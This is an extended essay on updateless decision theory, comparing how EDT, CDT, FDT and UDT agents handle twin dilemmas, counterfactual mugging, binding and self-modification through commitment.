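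Even without the coin, an agent that had always known it would move second would want to commit to returning cooperation, provided the first twin could foresee this and would cooperate in response. The second twin would then get 3 instead of 1. It is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after the ride, with the first twin as the driver.

### When only one twin can pay

In a second example, with a different kind of asymmetry, a fair coin determines which of two twins may pay $10 so that the other gets $100. The other twin has nothing to decide. Both know the rules, and each wants money only for herself.

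Before the toss, an EDT agent reasons that her twin would follow the same policy as her. A policy of paying if she is the payer is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0, so she would like them both to be agents who pay. Then she learns that she is the payer. Paying now costs her $10 and can't be evidence that her twin will pay her, because her twin is not the payer. She therefore refuses, and her twin would have refused in her place.

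The calculation is the same as in counterfactual mugging, but here the $100 goes to somebody who exists. If the payer cared about both twins equally, she would pay even if she weren't updateless, because together they gain $90. The dilemma arises only if a twin's concern for herself doesn't extend to her copy.

Suppose we remove the coin and let both twins pay at the same time. If both pay, each ends with $90, and if neither pays, each ends with nothing. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma again, and an updating EDT agent pays, since her paying is evidence that her twin pays too. With the coin toss, she loses that reason because she learns that her twin won't be paying anybody.

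An updateless CDT agent refuses to pay in the version with the coin. It holds its twin's policy fixed, so its own policy of paying costs $10 half the time and brings in nothing, an average loss of $5. An agent that cares only about its own money therefore pays only if it treats its policy as linked to its twin's and keeps judging that policy by the probabilities it had before the toss.

### Which information does the damage?

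In both examples, the twins have the same reason to cooperate until one of them learns something that separates her from the other. In the first example, the second twin learns what the first twin did. In the second example, the payer learns that her twin will not have a relevant choice. Either way, once she has updated, cooperating is no longer correlated with a better result for her.

Each case breaks one of the two assumptions under which planning and updating lead to the same choice. When the twins move in turn, the chance of seeing cooperation depends on how the second twin would respond to it. If a coin picks the payer instead, the chance of each observation is fixed, but the recipient's winnings depend on what the same policy has the payer do.

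Having different information doesn't by itself stop updating EDT agents from cooperating. If the twins in the one-shot dilemma are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each sees her own number, an updating EDT agent still cooperates as long as the choice in one room is good evidence about the choice in the other. She also cooperates if the twins move in turn, provided that the second twin doesn't see the first move and doesn't reason differently because she knows it has been made.

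That last condition can fail. A twin who hears that the other has already chosen may start to think that she can't influence that choice, a thought the first twin didn't have. Whether their choices still match then depends on the agents and can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

### Choosing one action at a time

The room numbers cause trouble of another kind for UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first theory, which chooses an action separately for each observation. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, without the quotation marks, its rule is

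π*(o) = argmax E_p(u | π*(o) = a), with a ranging over the actions in A_o.

Here o is the observation the agent has made and A_o is the set of actions available after it. The condition π*(o) = a means "I do a when I observe o". The expectation uses the prior p, so the agent assumes only that it *would* respond to o with a, not that o actually happened.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the agent as a program, S, and the world as a larger program that may run S in several places. When S chooses an output for an input, it fixes the output wherever the world program gives S that input. The choice also fixes the output of any logically equivalent program. Two exact twins with the same information are two runs of S on the same input, so if S cooperates on that input, both twins cooperate.

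UDT 1.0 also handles the illustrations above. On observing "I am the payer", an agent using it values paying at $45 and refusing at $0, as the planner did before the toss. When the twins move in turn and the agent sees its twin cooperate, it prefers to cooperate too, so long as its prior leaves some chance that it would cooperate when moving first. Choosing each line of the policy separately is enough in these cases because the best entry for each line doesn't depend on guessing the others correctly.

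Demski and colleagues describe a dilemma between twins that calls for updatelessness. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Let g be the agent's probability that it presses green on the other occasion, and suppose it treats that press as independent of this one. Then

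- pressing green is worth 10g
- pressing red is worth 5(1 − g).

Red is better if g is below 1/3. For example, an agent that puts g at 20% values green at $2 and red at $4. If it gives g that value on both occasions, it presses red twice and collects $5. Each press is the best response to the other, but pressing green twice would have earned more.

UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once, compares all four combinations. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ here only because the agent can tell the occasions apart. If the experimenter didn't say which press was which, both presses would be responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would press green each time.

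UDT 1.0 fails here because it has no way to choose the two responses together, not because of updating. It already ignores the observation when it sets its probabilities. An updating EDT agent has the same limitation, and with the same expectations about its other press, it would also choose red.

A better prior could solve the problem. If the agent were certain that its two presses matched, it would value green at $10 and red at $5. UDT 1.0, as set out in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), needs a function that takes an input, an output and a possible history of the world, and returns the probability of that history if the agent responds to that input with that output. Dai called this function the agent's "mathematical intuition", but neither he nor McAllister explains where its probabilities come from. With a suitable function, UDT 1.0 presses green twice, but someone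 must have built the right expectation into that function.

Certainty that the presses match would also be wrong for other games. In Dai's example, two copies with different inputs had to give different outputs. Suppose the twins in rooms 1 and 2 win only if one presses red and the other green. If each expects the other to press the same button as she does, she expects to lose whichever she presses. With UDT 1.1, the twins can each choose the policy "red in room 1, green in room 2". The reverse policy is equally good, so they also need the same tie-breaking rule, which they have if they run the same code.

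In UDT 1.1, McAllister's function takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs instead of a single input and output, which makes the search much larger. Twenty possible observations with two actions each give more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible for powerful agents to choose everything in one big computation.

### When the twins are not identical

Exact copies make the theories easier to state, but most similar agents differ somewhere in how they reason. SMK (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that such differences prevent FDT agents from cooperating with each other, but don't prevent evidential agents from doing so. SMK compares two updateless theories. One evaluates a policy by what would follow from it logically, as FDT does, and the other evaluates it by conditional probability.

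Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. They sample possible outcomes instead of considering them all, or use rules of thumb when planning takes too long. Two agents will probably do this differently, which means they run different algorithms. When an FDT agent then considers changing the output of its own algorithm, it treats the other agent's output as fixed. Like a CDT agent, it does better by defecting whatever the other does.

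The two approximations may still be correlated, because both derive from the same ideal. Suppose an agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each twin independently follows the recommendation 90% of the time. The twins then make the same choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An evidential agent values cooperating at 2.46 and defecting at 1.72, so it cooperates. If each twin follows the ideal only 80% of the time, the probability of the same choice falls to 0.68, and the agent defects.

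SMK also requires that nothing "screen off" the correlation, which is more demanding than it may look. In the example, one twin's act is evidence about the other's only because the agent doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends. If the agent becomes certain that the theory recommends cooperating, it expects its twin to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so the evidential agent also defects. In this model, its advantage over FDT lasts only while it is unsure what the ideal theory recommends.

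An FDT agent could reply that it might be running exactly the same algorithm as its opponent. Let s be the probability of that, and let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the algorithms differ. With the payoffs used here, FDT cooperates if s is greater than (1 + p)/(3 + p), which lies between one third and one half. SMK thinks that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference breaks the link, so the chance of an exact match would be far too small.

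Perhaps the agents need only match on this one problem. A prisoner's dilemma is simple, and two programs that play chess quite differently might still handle it the same way. SMK considers a version of this objection, in which both agents follow the ideal theory on easy problems and approximate it on hard ones. It replies that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place, because it treats an algorithm as the complete table of its answers. That seems too strict, since a disagreement elsewhere in the table needn't affect the entry for this game. But SMK also doubts that real situations divide neatly into separate problems, or that agents would follow the ideal exactly in the ones that matter, and these doubts are harder to dismiss.

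Charlie Steiner, replying to SMK, objected to taking the diagram of logical causes so literally. He argued that people add logical causes to a model because doing so helps them work out what happens when they make decisions, and that different agents may reasonably draw the model differently. An FDT agent could then treat two similar programs as instances of one computation, but it is hard to explain when programs are similar enough. FDT's defenders Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares wrote that an FDT agent would cooperate with someone running "a close approximation" of its algorithm, but SMK could find no explanation of why an approximation would be enough.

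Even evidential agents may not cooperate if two developers start their systems from different principles and let them improve separately, because the correlation may be too weak for either theory to recommend it. SMK accepts this and claims only that anyone who wants an updateless theory that cooperates reliably with similar opponents has a reason to prefer the evidential kind. Both theories are updateless, so the argument bears on which kind of dependence counts and gives no reason for or against updating.

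### Agents too far away to meet

The same distinction helps with a dispute about whether cooperation over great distances requires the agents to be updateless. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason much as we do but whom we can never contact. An agent that helps to satisfy their values gets evidence that they are helping to satisfy its own. This idea is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

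Some people who work on these questions think this case doesn't call for updatelessness, because it is just a twin dilemma with more players. They are right about the simplest version. Suppose the first of three agents can pay $10 to give the second $100, the second can do the same for the third, and the third for the first. They choose without observing one another. Each agent both gives and receives, so for an updating EDT agent, paying is evidence that it will also receive $100, a net gain of $90. This is true however far apart the agents are.

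The answer changes if an agent learns that it can give but has nothing to receive. It is then in the position of the twin who learned that she was the payer, and an updating agent that cares only about its own values stops cooperating. Information about values can have a less extreme effect. An agent may discover that values like its own are common or that its side controls most of the resources. An updating agent considers this when deciding how much to concede to the others, while an updateless agent would ignore it and might give other values considerably more weight. People who think updatelessness matters for this kind of cooperation have such cases in mind.

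SMK points out that most real dilemmas are at least slightly asymmetric, since the players rarely value the outcomes in exactly the same way. SMK suggests that a logically causal agent be updateless about which side of the game it is on. It would adopt the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate", and the choice of that policy is symmetric even though the game isn't.

The device has a drawback when the sides differ in ability as well as in payoffs. An agent with more computing power might have to leave some of it unused to reason as it would have on the weaker side. SMK also notes that the prior must give enough probability to having been on the other side. In the coin example, even an updateless EDT agent refuses to pay if its prior probability of being the payer is above 10/11, the same limit as in counterfactual mugging.

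## Why regard updatelessness as a change an agent makes to itself?

An agent that updates can often foresee that it will make choices it would now prefer to avoid. For example, before the predictor tosses the coin in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent knows that it will refuse to pay after heads, and that it would do better on average if it were going to pay. If it can change how it will choose later, it can evaluate making that change like any other act, and its present theory recommends doing so. So an agent may become updateless without anyone having shown that its original theory was wrong.

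### The argument from anticipated problems

1. The agent thinks it may meet a problem in which the best plan differs from what it would do after updating.
2. By the probabilities it has now, following the plan is worth more than choosing afresh when the time comes.
3. It can adopt the plan now, in a way that settles what it does later, at a cost smaller than the expected gain.
4. Adopting the plan is therefore better, by its present theory, than carrying on as it is.

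Suppose an EDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will face counterfactual mugging tomorrow, with $10 to pay and $100 to gain. If it stays as it is, it will refuse to pay, and the encounter is worth nothing. If it turns itself into an agent that pays, the encounter is worth $45. The change is worth 0.01 × $45 = $0.45, so the agent should make the change if it costs less than that. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the best policy is worth $979,010 more than what an EDT agent would do, so even a one-in-a-million chance of facing that problem makes the change worth about 98 cents.

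The agent can't list every such problem in advance. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a "meta-commitment" that also covers the problems it hasn't foreseen. The agent commits to act as it would have wanted to commit, had it known about the problem when it made the meta-commitment. An agent that starts with theory X and does this becomes the son of X. In most problems, the best plan consists of the actions that are best after updating, so the meta-commitment doesn't change what the agent does and only adds the effort of working out the plan.

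The third step depends on when the agent commits. With transparent boxes, a CDT agent has to commit before the predictor makes its forecast, but an EDT agent only has to commit before it looks at the boxes. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. Committing to one box is useless to a CDT agent in this case, because it can't influence a forecast that has already been made. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes can still commit before it looks, and its commitment is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the large box.

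Updatelessness differs from the familiar cases in which agents restrict their own later choices. Meacham describes an agent that knows how a coin landed and expects to forget it before it can bet. Another agent values only happiness and expects to end up valuing only money. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Each of them distrusts a later self that will have lost information, changed its values or given in to temptation. The agent that has just heard "heads" in counterfactual mugging has none of these faults. It remembers everything and wants what it always wanted. It refuses to pay because it knows more than it did before, which is a strange thing for an agent to protect itself against.

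### What the argument does not need

The argument allows the agent to keep updating its beliefs after it modifies itself. When the predictor says "heads", the modified agent can be certain that the coin landed heads, but this certainty no longer determines whether the agent pays. Until the modification, the agent updates its beliefs and maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

Even an entirely selfish agent that doesn't care about possibilities it knows to be unreal has enough reason to make the change. When it does so, tails is still as likely as heads, so it may really receive the $100. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* treats intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds as a separate motive for updateless behaviour. Without modifying itself, an agent with such preferences might pay after heads because it cares about the branch where the coin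 landed tails.

The argument also doesn't show whether paying is rational when the time comes, since it evaluates only the earlier act of adopting the policy. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He explains that committing turns your later self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making its own decision, and a convinced two-boxer can accept all of this.

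The argument therefore needs only weak premises, which is its main attraction. But an agent that never had the chance to commit itself can't use it to decide what to do.

### How the argument arose

The LessWrong forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* faults both standard theories, CDT and EDT, as "dynamically inconsistent" about counterfactual mugging, because agents that follow them refuse when they face the problem but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. It adds that this kind of inconsistency gives systems an incentive to modify themselves, and that doing so is inherently risky.

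Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar argument in 2009, when Wei Dai first set out his theory. Yudkowsky thought that if an agent expects to face counterfactual muggings, updateless behaviour is the reflectively consistent kind, the kind the agent would still endorse after considering how it chooses. He said decision theorists might have to accept Dai's algorithm unless somebody found a simpler one that produced the same behaviour, though he called the face-value interpretation of Dai's algorithm a huge bullet to bite.

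One could draw two different conclusions from that argument. The first is that a theory can't be right if its own followers would want to abandon it, so the updateless theory is correct. The second is that nothing is wrong with the original theory, which recommends a change of procedure in some circumstances, as it might recommend buying insurance. Benja Fallenstein defended the second conclusion in an April 2010 post, "Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory". Fallenstein agreed that an agent expecting a counterfactual mugging would want to become one that pays, and argued that there was no other reason to pay.

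Fallenstein was partly replying to Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), which gives two cases that show why the question matters.

In one example, a predictor will toss a fair coin, either in one minute or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The agent will choose the time, but only on the last day of the five years, and the predictor acts on a forecast of that choice. Today the agent prefers the late toss, because it gives everyone at least five more years. On the last day, an updating EDT agent would prefer the early toss. Since the agent is still alive, an early toss must have landed tails, whereas a late toss leaves a 50% chance that everyone dies tomorrow. An agent that foresees this should bind itself today to choose the late toss.

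In the other case, the predictor hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, forecast whether the agent would one day press a certain button, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, the predictor did nothing. If it landed heads and the predictor expected the agent to press the button, it set the device to destroy the Earth when the agent did so. If it landed heads and the predictor expected the agent not to press, it set the device to destroy the Earth immediately.

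Dai thinks that the cases have the same structure and that the agent should press the button, which corresponds to choosing the late toss. But if self-modification is the only reason to be updateless, the cases differ. In the coin-toss case, there was a time five years earlier when an early toss might still have killed the agent. Nobody has ever been in that position with the button, since everyone who ever lived could know that the Earth had survived the past million years. Given that knowledge, leaving the button alone is safe and pressing it brings an even chance of destruction, so no one ever had a reason to bind themselves to press.

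Fallenstein later gave a milder example, in which a predictor says that it tossed a coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had landed the other way. The agent has always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so it never had a motive to become an agent that pays in this case. By 2014 Fallenstein had come to think that the agent should pay anyway, for reasons that concern agents that never bound themselves.

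Readers of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* disagreed in a similar way. One thought that what he might have wanted to commit to before the universe began had little to do with which news he should now call bad. Another replied that the purpose of theories like UDT is to make the best decision at any time *without* having to commit in advance. Fallenstein's 2010 position abandons that goal. On this view, updatelessness is what Aydin Mohseni, in 2025, called an adaptive self-modification. Its value depends on the situations an agent expects to meet, so an agent that was sure it would never meet a predictor or a copy would have no reason to adopt it.

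### The power to bind oneself

Philosophers had already studied what an agent gains by committing itself. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described several cases in which rational agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves to a course of action. In one of these cases, which Meacham sets out, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, starting with half of the apple, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 units for her.

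Eve treats each choice as independent of the others. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting one more never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so accepting is always better. She takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, though she could have had 0 by taking nothing. If she could bind herself at the start, she might take the first hundred pieces and stop, which would give her almost the whole apple and keep her in Eden.

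Satan's apple involves no predictor, and Eve learns nothing that changes her mind, so refusing to update wouldn't help her by itself. An agent using UDT 1.0, which picks one action at a time, would also take every piece if it treated its choices as independent. Eve needs to choose her whole plan at once and then stick to it. Binding oneself can therefore help even when updating isn't the problem, so a gain from binding isn't always evidence for updatelessness.

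Meacham distinguishes two things "binding" might mean. On one account, an agent that can bind itself has extra options. For every plan it could follow, it can also perform a single act now that leads to the same outcome as the plan. On the other account, the agent has no extra options but has exceptional willpower, so it always does what it planned.

Meacham argues that this kind of willpower doesn't help an agent that keeps following standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory, the agent will do what it would have done anyway. It can't carry out a plan that departs from the theory and still follow the theory, so only the extra options make a difference.

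This helps to explain why the son of EDT is a different agent. An agent that still chooses by EDT will take the $1,000 it sees in a transparent box, even if it earlier resolved to leave it. But it can use EDT to decide to replace its decision procedure with one that leaves the money. After the replacement, the agent no longer follows EDT with updating.

In defense of standard decision theory, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that agents who can't bind themselves are not irrational for that reason, even though some situations exploit them. Meacham turns this into what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

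The Binding Principle would greatly strengthen the case for EDT. EDT's supporters argue that one-boxers end up rich, and critics reply that EDT agents end up poor when the boxes are transparent. The principle lets supporters dismiss this reply, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would commit, before looking, to taking only one box. The principle doesn't help CDT in this way in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

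Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle. He argues that a problem with a binding option is a different problem, so the fact that Eve would do well if she could bind herself doesn't excuse her doing badly in the original.

Meacham compares this with an older defence of CDT. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made well known, Death predicts which of two cities a man will go to and waits for him there. Deciding on either city, Damascus or Aleppo, gives the man reason to think the other would be safer, so a CDT agent can never be satisfied with its decision. Some defenders of CDT replied that the man could toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of surviving if Death can't predict how it lands. But this reply adds an option and assumes a limit on Death's predictions, so it tells us little about what the man should do without a coin. Meacham remarks that being omniscient would help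 the man too, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the ground that omniscient agents wouldn't need it.

Meacham answers this excuse with a theory that avoids the bad results whether or not agents can bind themselves. Under his cohesive decision theory, agents should choose whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to, judged by their initial probabilities.

I think Meacham's criticism is right, but it applies to only one use of the argument from anticipated problems. Someone who says that an EDT agent should modify itself if it can doesn't need the Binding Principle, because the claim already assumes that the agent has the option. The principle is needed to argue that EDT's losses in the transparent problem don't matter because an EDT agent would have modified itself, since some EDT agents will look into the boxes before they have had the chance. The self-modification reading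 can therefore explain why updateless agents might be common, but defending EDT's advice to an agent that is still unmodified would take further argument.

### A separate theory of commitment

Elias Schmied has proposed treating this kind of self-modification as a separate subject called commitment theory, which would study how an agent should force its later selves to choose irrationally. Decision theory would study which choices are rational.

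In Schmied's first example, a predictor knows an embarrassing secret about an agent and threatens to publish it unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat has a small downside for the predictor, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Everyone can agree that it would be good to commit in advance to not paying, because then the predictor won't make the threat. Since there are many such cases, Schmied suggests making one general commitment as soon as possible to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that makes this commitment will behave much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that it can change the past or that leaving $1,000 in a box is rational.

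Describing updatelessness as self-modification removes some of the disagreement about FDT, because many people who find its advice absurd as an account of rational choice don't object to it as an account of useful promises to oneself. Schmied also points out that people can do something similar, as when someone resolves in the evening to get up early and then does so without wanting to. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution when their life was at stake is an empirical question.

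Schmied describes the large commitment as tautologically good, and here the proposal claims too much. "Whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to" has no definite meaning until we say when, and by whose probabilities. An agent making the commitment today can only judge it by today's probabilities. By those, it's a mistake to include a promise to pay the predictor who would have turned Alpha Centauri purple, because the agent already knows that this promise could only cost it money. What is close to a tautology is that an agent should make the commitments that look good to it now. Schmied wants the wider commitment, which covers coins that had already landed, and that needs a separate argument. (Schmied doesn't ultimately favour the commitment framing either, and thinks that nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it was supposed to set aside.)

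### Contracts and blindfolds

An agent that can't rewrite itself may be able to get the same gains by asking somebody else to enforce the plan. Suppose that before the toss in counterfactual mugging, the agent signs a contract that fines it $11 if it is asked for the $10 and refuses. After heads, it compares losing $10 with losing $11, so it pays. If the predictor knows about the contract, signing it is worth $45, just as self-modification would be.

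The contract doesn't change how the agent chooses. Its later self still updates and picks what looks best. The fine for refusing makes paying look best, so nobody has to defend an irrational choice. But the agent needs a third party who will notice a refusal and can collect the fine. It also has to foresee the problem in enough detail to write it into a contract. An agent that expects a few well-defined encounters may prefer contracts, while self-modification is more useful to one that expects many unfamiliar encounters.

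It might also avoid the information that will lead it astray. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius in which this would be worth a good deal to an EDT agent. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on every game, with these payoffs:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 |
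| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70 |

Anyone would back the Yankees. Now suppose that before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. Whichever it hears, an EDT agent prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So it backs the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the ten games, whereas without the predictor it would have expected to win $7.

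Such an agent would pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the predictor. This is odd because free information never lowers an updating agent's expected utility when the two assumptions about planning and updating hold. Here, the chance of each observation depends on the agent's policy. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears "you will win" 90% of the time, while someone who always backs the Red Sox hears it 10% of the time. Once the EDT agent has heard the announcement, it no longer takes this dependence into account. It could also commit to backing the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and would then expect to win $7, the same as if it avoided hearing the prediction.

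According to Meacham, a CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees throughout and expects to win $7. This isn't entirely clear, because if a CDT agent fully expects to back the Yankees and then hears that it will lose, it can infer that the Red Sox will win, which gives it a reason to switch. But this doubt about CDT doesn't help the updating EDT agent.

Ignorance is a cruder remedy than commitment because the agent gives up useful information along with the harmful information. A blindfolded agent in the transparent Newcomb problem gets only $10 less than it would with the best plan, but it could lose much more if it needed to see for some other reason. Often the agent can't remain ignorant at all. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money only after heads, so the request reveals how the coin landed. Parfit's hitchhiker would have to avoid finding out that it had reached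 the city. These agents need to follow the plan even after learning the information.

### Would evolution do the same work?

A disposition can also become common without anybody choosing it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explores this possibility by placing FDT in an evolving population, where it competes with other theories. FDT differs from CDT both in what it counts as dependence and in whether it updates, so success against CDT wouldn't by itself show that refusing to update caused it.

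The dilemma in which players move in turn better isolates the effect of updating. Suppose a population contains updateless and updating EDT agents. They meet in random pairs, a coin flip determines who moves first, and each can tell which kind of agent the other is. The payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma.

Two updateless agents cooperate and get 3 each, while two updating agents defect and get 1 each. In a mixed pair, the result depends on who moves first. If the updating agent moves first, it can foresee that the updateless agent will cooperate in return, so both cooperate and get 3. If the updateless agent moves first, it can foresee that the other would take advantage of its cooperation, so both defect and get 1. Averaged over the two orders, each agent in a mixed pair gets 2.

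If x is the share of updateless agents, the average payoffs in the population are

- updateless: 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x
- updating: 2x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + x.

The updateless agents' payoff is higher by 1 whatever their share of the population, so if payoffs determine how many offspring an agent has, updateless agents will spread even if there are few of them at first.

This depends heavily on the agents' ability to recognise each other. An impostor might look updateless without being so. When it moves second against an updateless agent, it sees the other cooperate, defects, and gets 5. When it moves first, it cooperates and gets 3. The impostor averages 4 in these meetings, while the updateless agent averages 1.5. Since updateless agents get only 3 from one another, impostors can invade a population of them. Natural selection then favours agents that only look committed, until the others learn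 to detect them.

The argument from anticipated problems also assumes that the predictor will know about the change. If no predictor or partner can detect the change, an agent that rewrites itself gives up the $1,000, or pays the $10, and gets nothing in return.

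## What would an evidential agent turn itself into?

An agent modifies itself only if it expects to benefit, and that expectation depends on its decision theory. A causal agent considers only how the change will affect predictors that examine it afterward. An evidential agent also considers predictors that examined it long before the change, as long as it hasn't learned what they predicted. So two agents that face the same problems can turn into different successors.

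The "son of X" at a given time is the agent that a follower of theory X would turn itself into at that time, if it could adopt any policy it liked. Write E_t for an expectation that takes account of everything the agent has learned by time t. Then

son of CDT: adopts the π with the highest E_t[U given do(I adopt π)]

son of EDT: adopts the π with the highest E_t[U given that I adopt π].

UDT 1.1's rule has nearly the same form as the second rule, but it uses a fixed prior that may date from long before t.

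The definition specifies an agent's origin but not how the agent chooses, which we have to work out one problem at a time. The answer also depends on which problems the parent expects. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a hypothetical predictor, Upsilon, that rewards only agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A parent that expected to meet Upsilon often would turn itself into an agent that chooses alphabetically, whatever theory it started from. To exclude such cases, we assume that predictors respond only to what an agent would do, not to how it decides.

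### Wyeth's proposal and the sequential theories

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) offers the son of EDT as a conventional alternative to UDT. This agent uses EDT to choose a policy, based on everything it currently knows. It should then succeed in Newcomb-like problems to the extent that it anticipated them, which Wyeth thinks is arguably the reasonable thing to ask.

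Wyeth adds that this is "roughly equivalent" to a theory that Everitt and colleagues worked out in 2015, sequential policy-evidential decision theory. They were extending EDT to agents that act and observe repeatedly, and found two ways of doing it. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation, u(e) the utility that comes with it, and μ the agent's model of the world. The value of taking a and following policy π afterwards is

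action version: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

policy version: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, and π from the next step on) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

The sums run over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from there. The action version treats only the next action as evidence about the next observation, while the policy version also treats everything the agent plans to do later as evidence.

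The difference shows when an agent may look into the closed box before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues give these values for a predictor that errs 1% of the time:

| Policy | Action version | Policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |

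Under the action version, deciding to look is no evidence about the contents, so the agent expects to find the box full half the time. Under the policy version, planning to take one box after looking is already evidence that the box is full. A son of EDT would value the plan the same way, so Wyeth's comparison holds up to this point.

But both versions also require the agent's policy to be time-consistent, meaning that the agent would still prefer each action when the time came to take it. An agent that has seen a full box prefers to take both boxes, so this requirement rules out looking and then taking one box, and the policy-evidential agent avoids looking. A son of EDT can look and still take one box, because it has replaced the decision procedure that would have made it take both.

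Counterfactual mugging brings out a second difference. In the formula of Everitt and colleagues, conditioning on a policy means conditioning on the histories in which the agent's actual actions fit that policy. After tails, nobody asks the agent for money, so the tails histories fit "pay after heads" and "refuse after heads" equally well. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it is as likely as not to be the kind that pays. It then expects $50 on average after tails, whichever policy it considers:

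- pay: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 50 = $20
- refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = $25.

So it would refuse to pay even when planning in advance. A son of EDT treats adopting a policy as something it does now, and that act is evidence about what the predictor will find after tails. It therefore values paying at $45 and refusing at $0. The son of EDT is closer to ordinary EDT with an extra action for adopting each policy than to the policy version. With those extra actions, even the action version gets counterfactual mugging right.

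### The son of CDT

The causal case is simpler, and it shows what the evidential agent gains. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor later will turn itself into an agent that takes one box. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that this new agent, the son, treats the moment its parent wrote its code as special. The son takes one box if the predictor examined the son itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the parent and worked out from it what the son would do, even though that prediction may be just as accurate. Any agents the son creates will treat the same moment as special.

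A CDT agent has at least a small reason to write this exception into its successor, unless it is certain that it will never meet a forecast made before the change. Suppose it does meet one, and at the moment of the change it gives probability p to the box being full. It then values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more. So by the agent's own estimate, a successor that one-boxes against old forecasts forgoes $1,000 each time.

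Copies raise the same issue. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that can modify itself at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can modify themselves at time 3, and they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at time 4. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. At time 1, a CDT agent modifies itself to cooperate, since both copies will inherit the change. If it hasn't done this by time 3, it treats the other copy's decision as independent of its own and doesn't modify itself. Its preferences are the same at both times, but by time 3 it can no longer causally affect the other copy's behaviour.

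Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show that this matters. In the ordinary version, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly may release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it. If the CDT agent could bind itself before the researcher got its code, it would commit to refusing, and the researcher would not release the virus.

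In the "retro" version, the order of events is different:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's *original* source code.
2. The agent gets a chance to modify itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will have modified itself and whether it will pay, and then decides whether to release the virus.
4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

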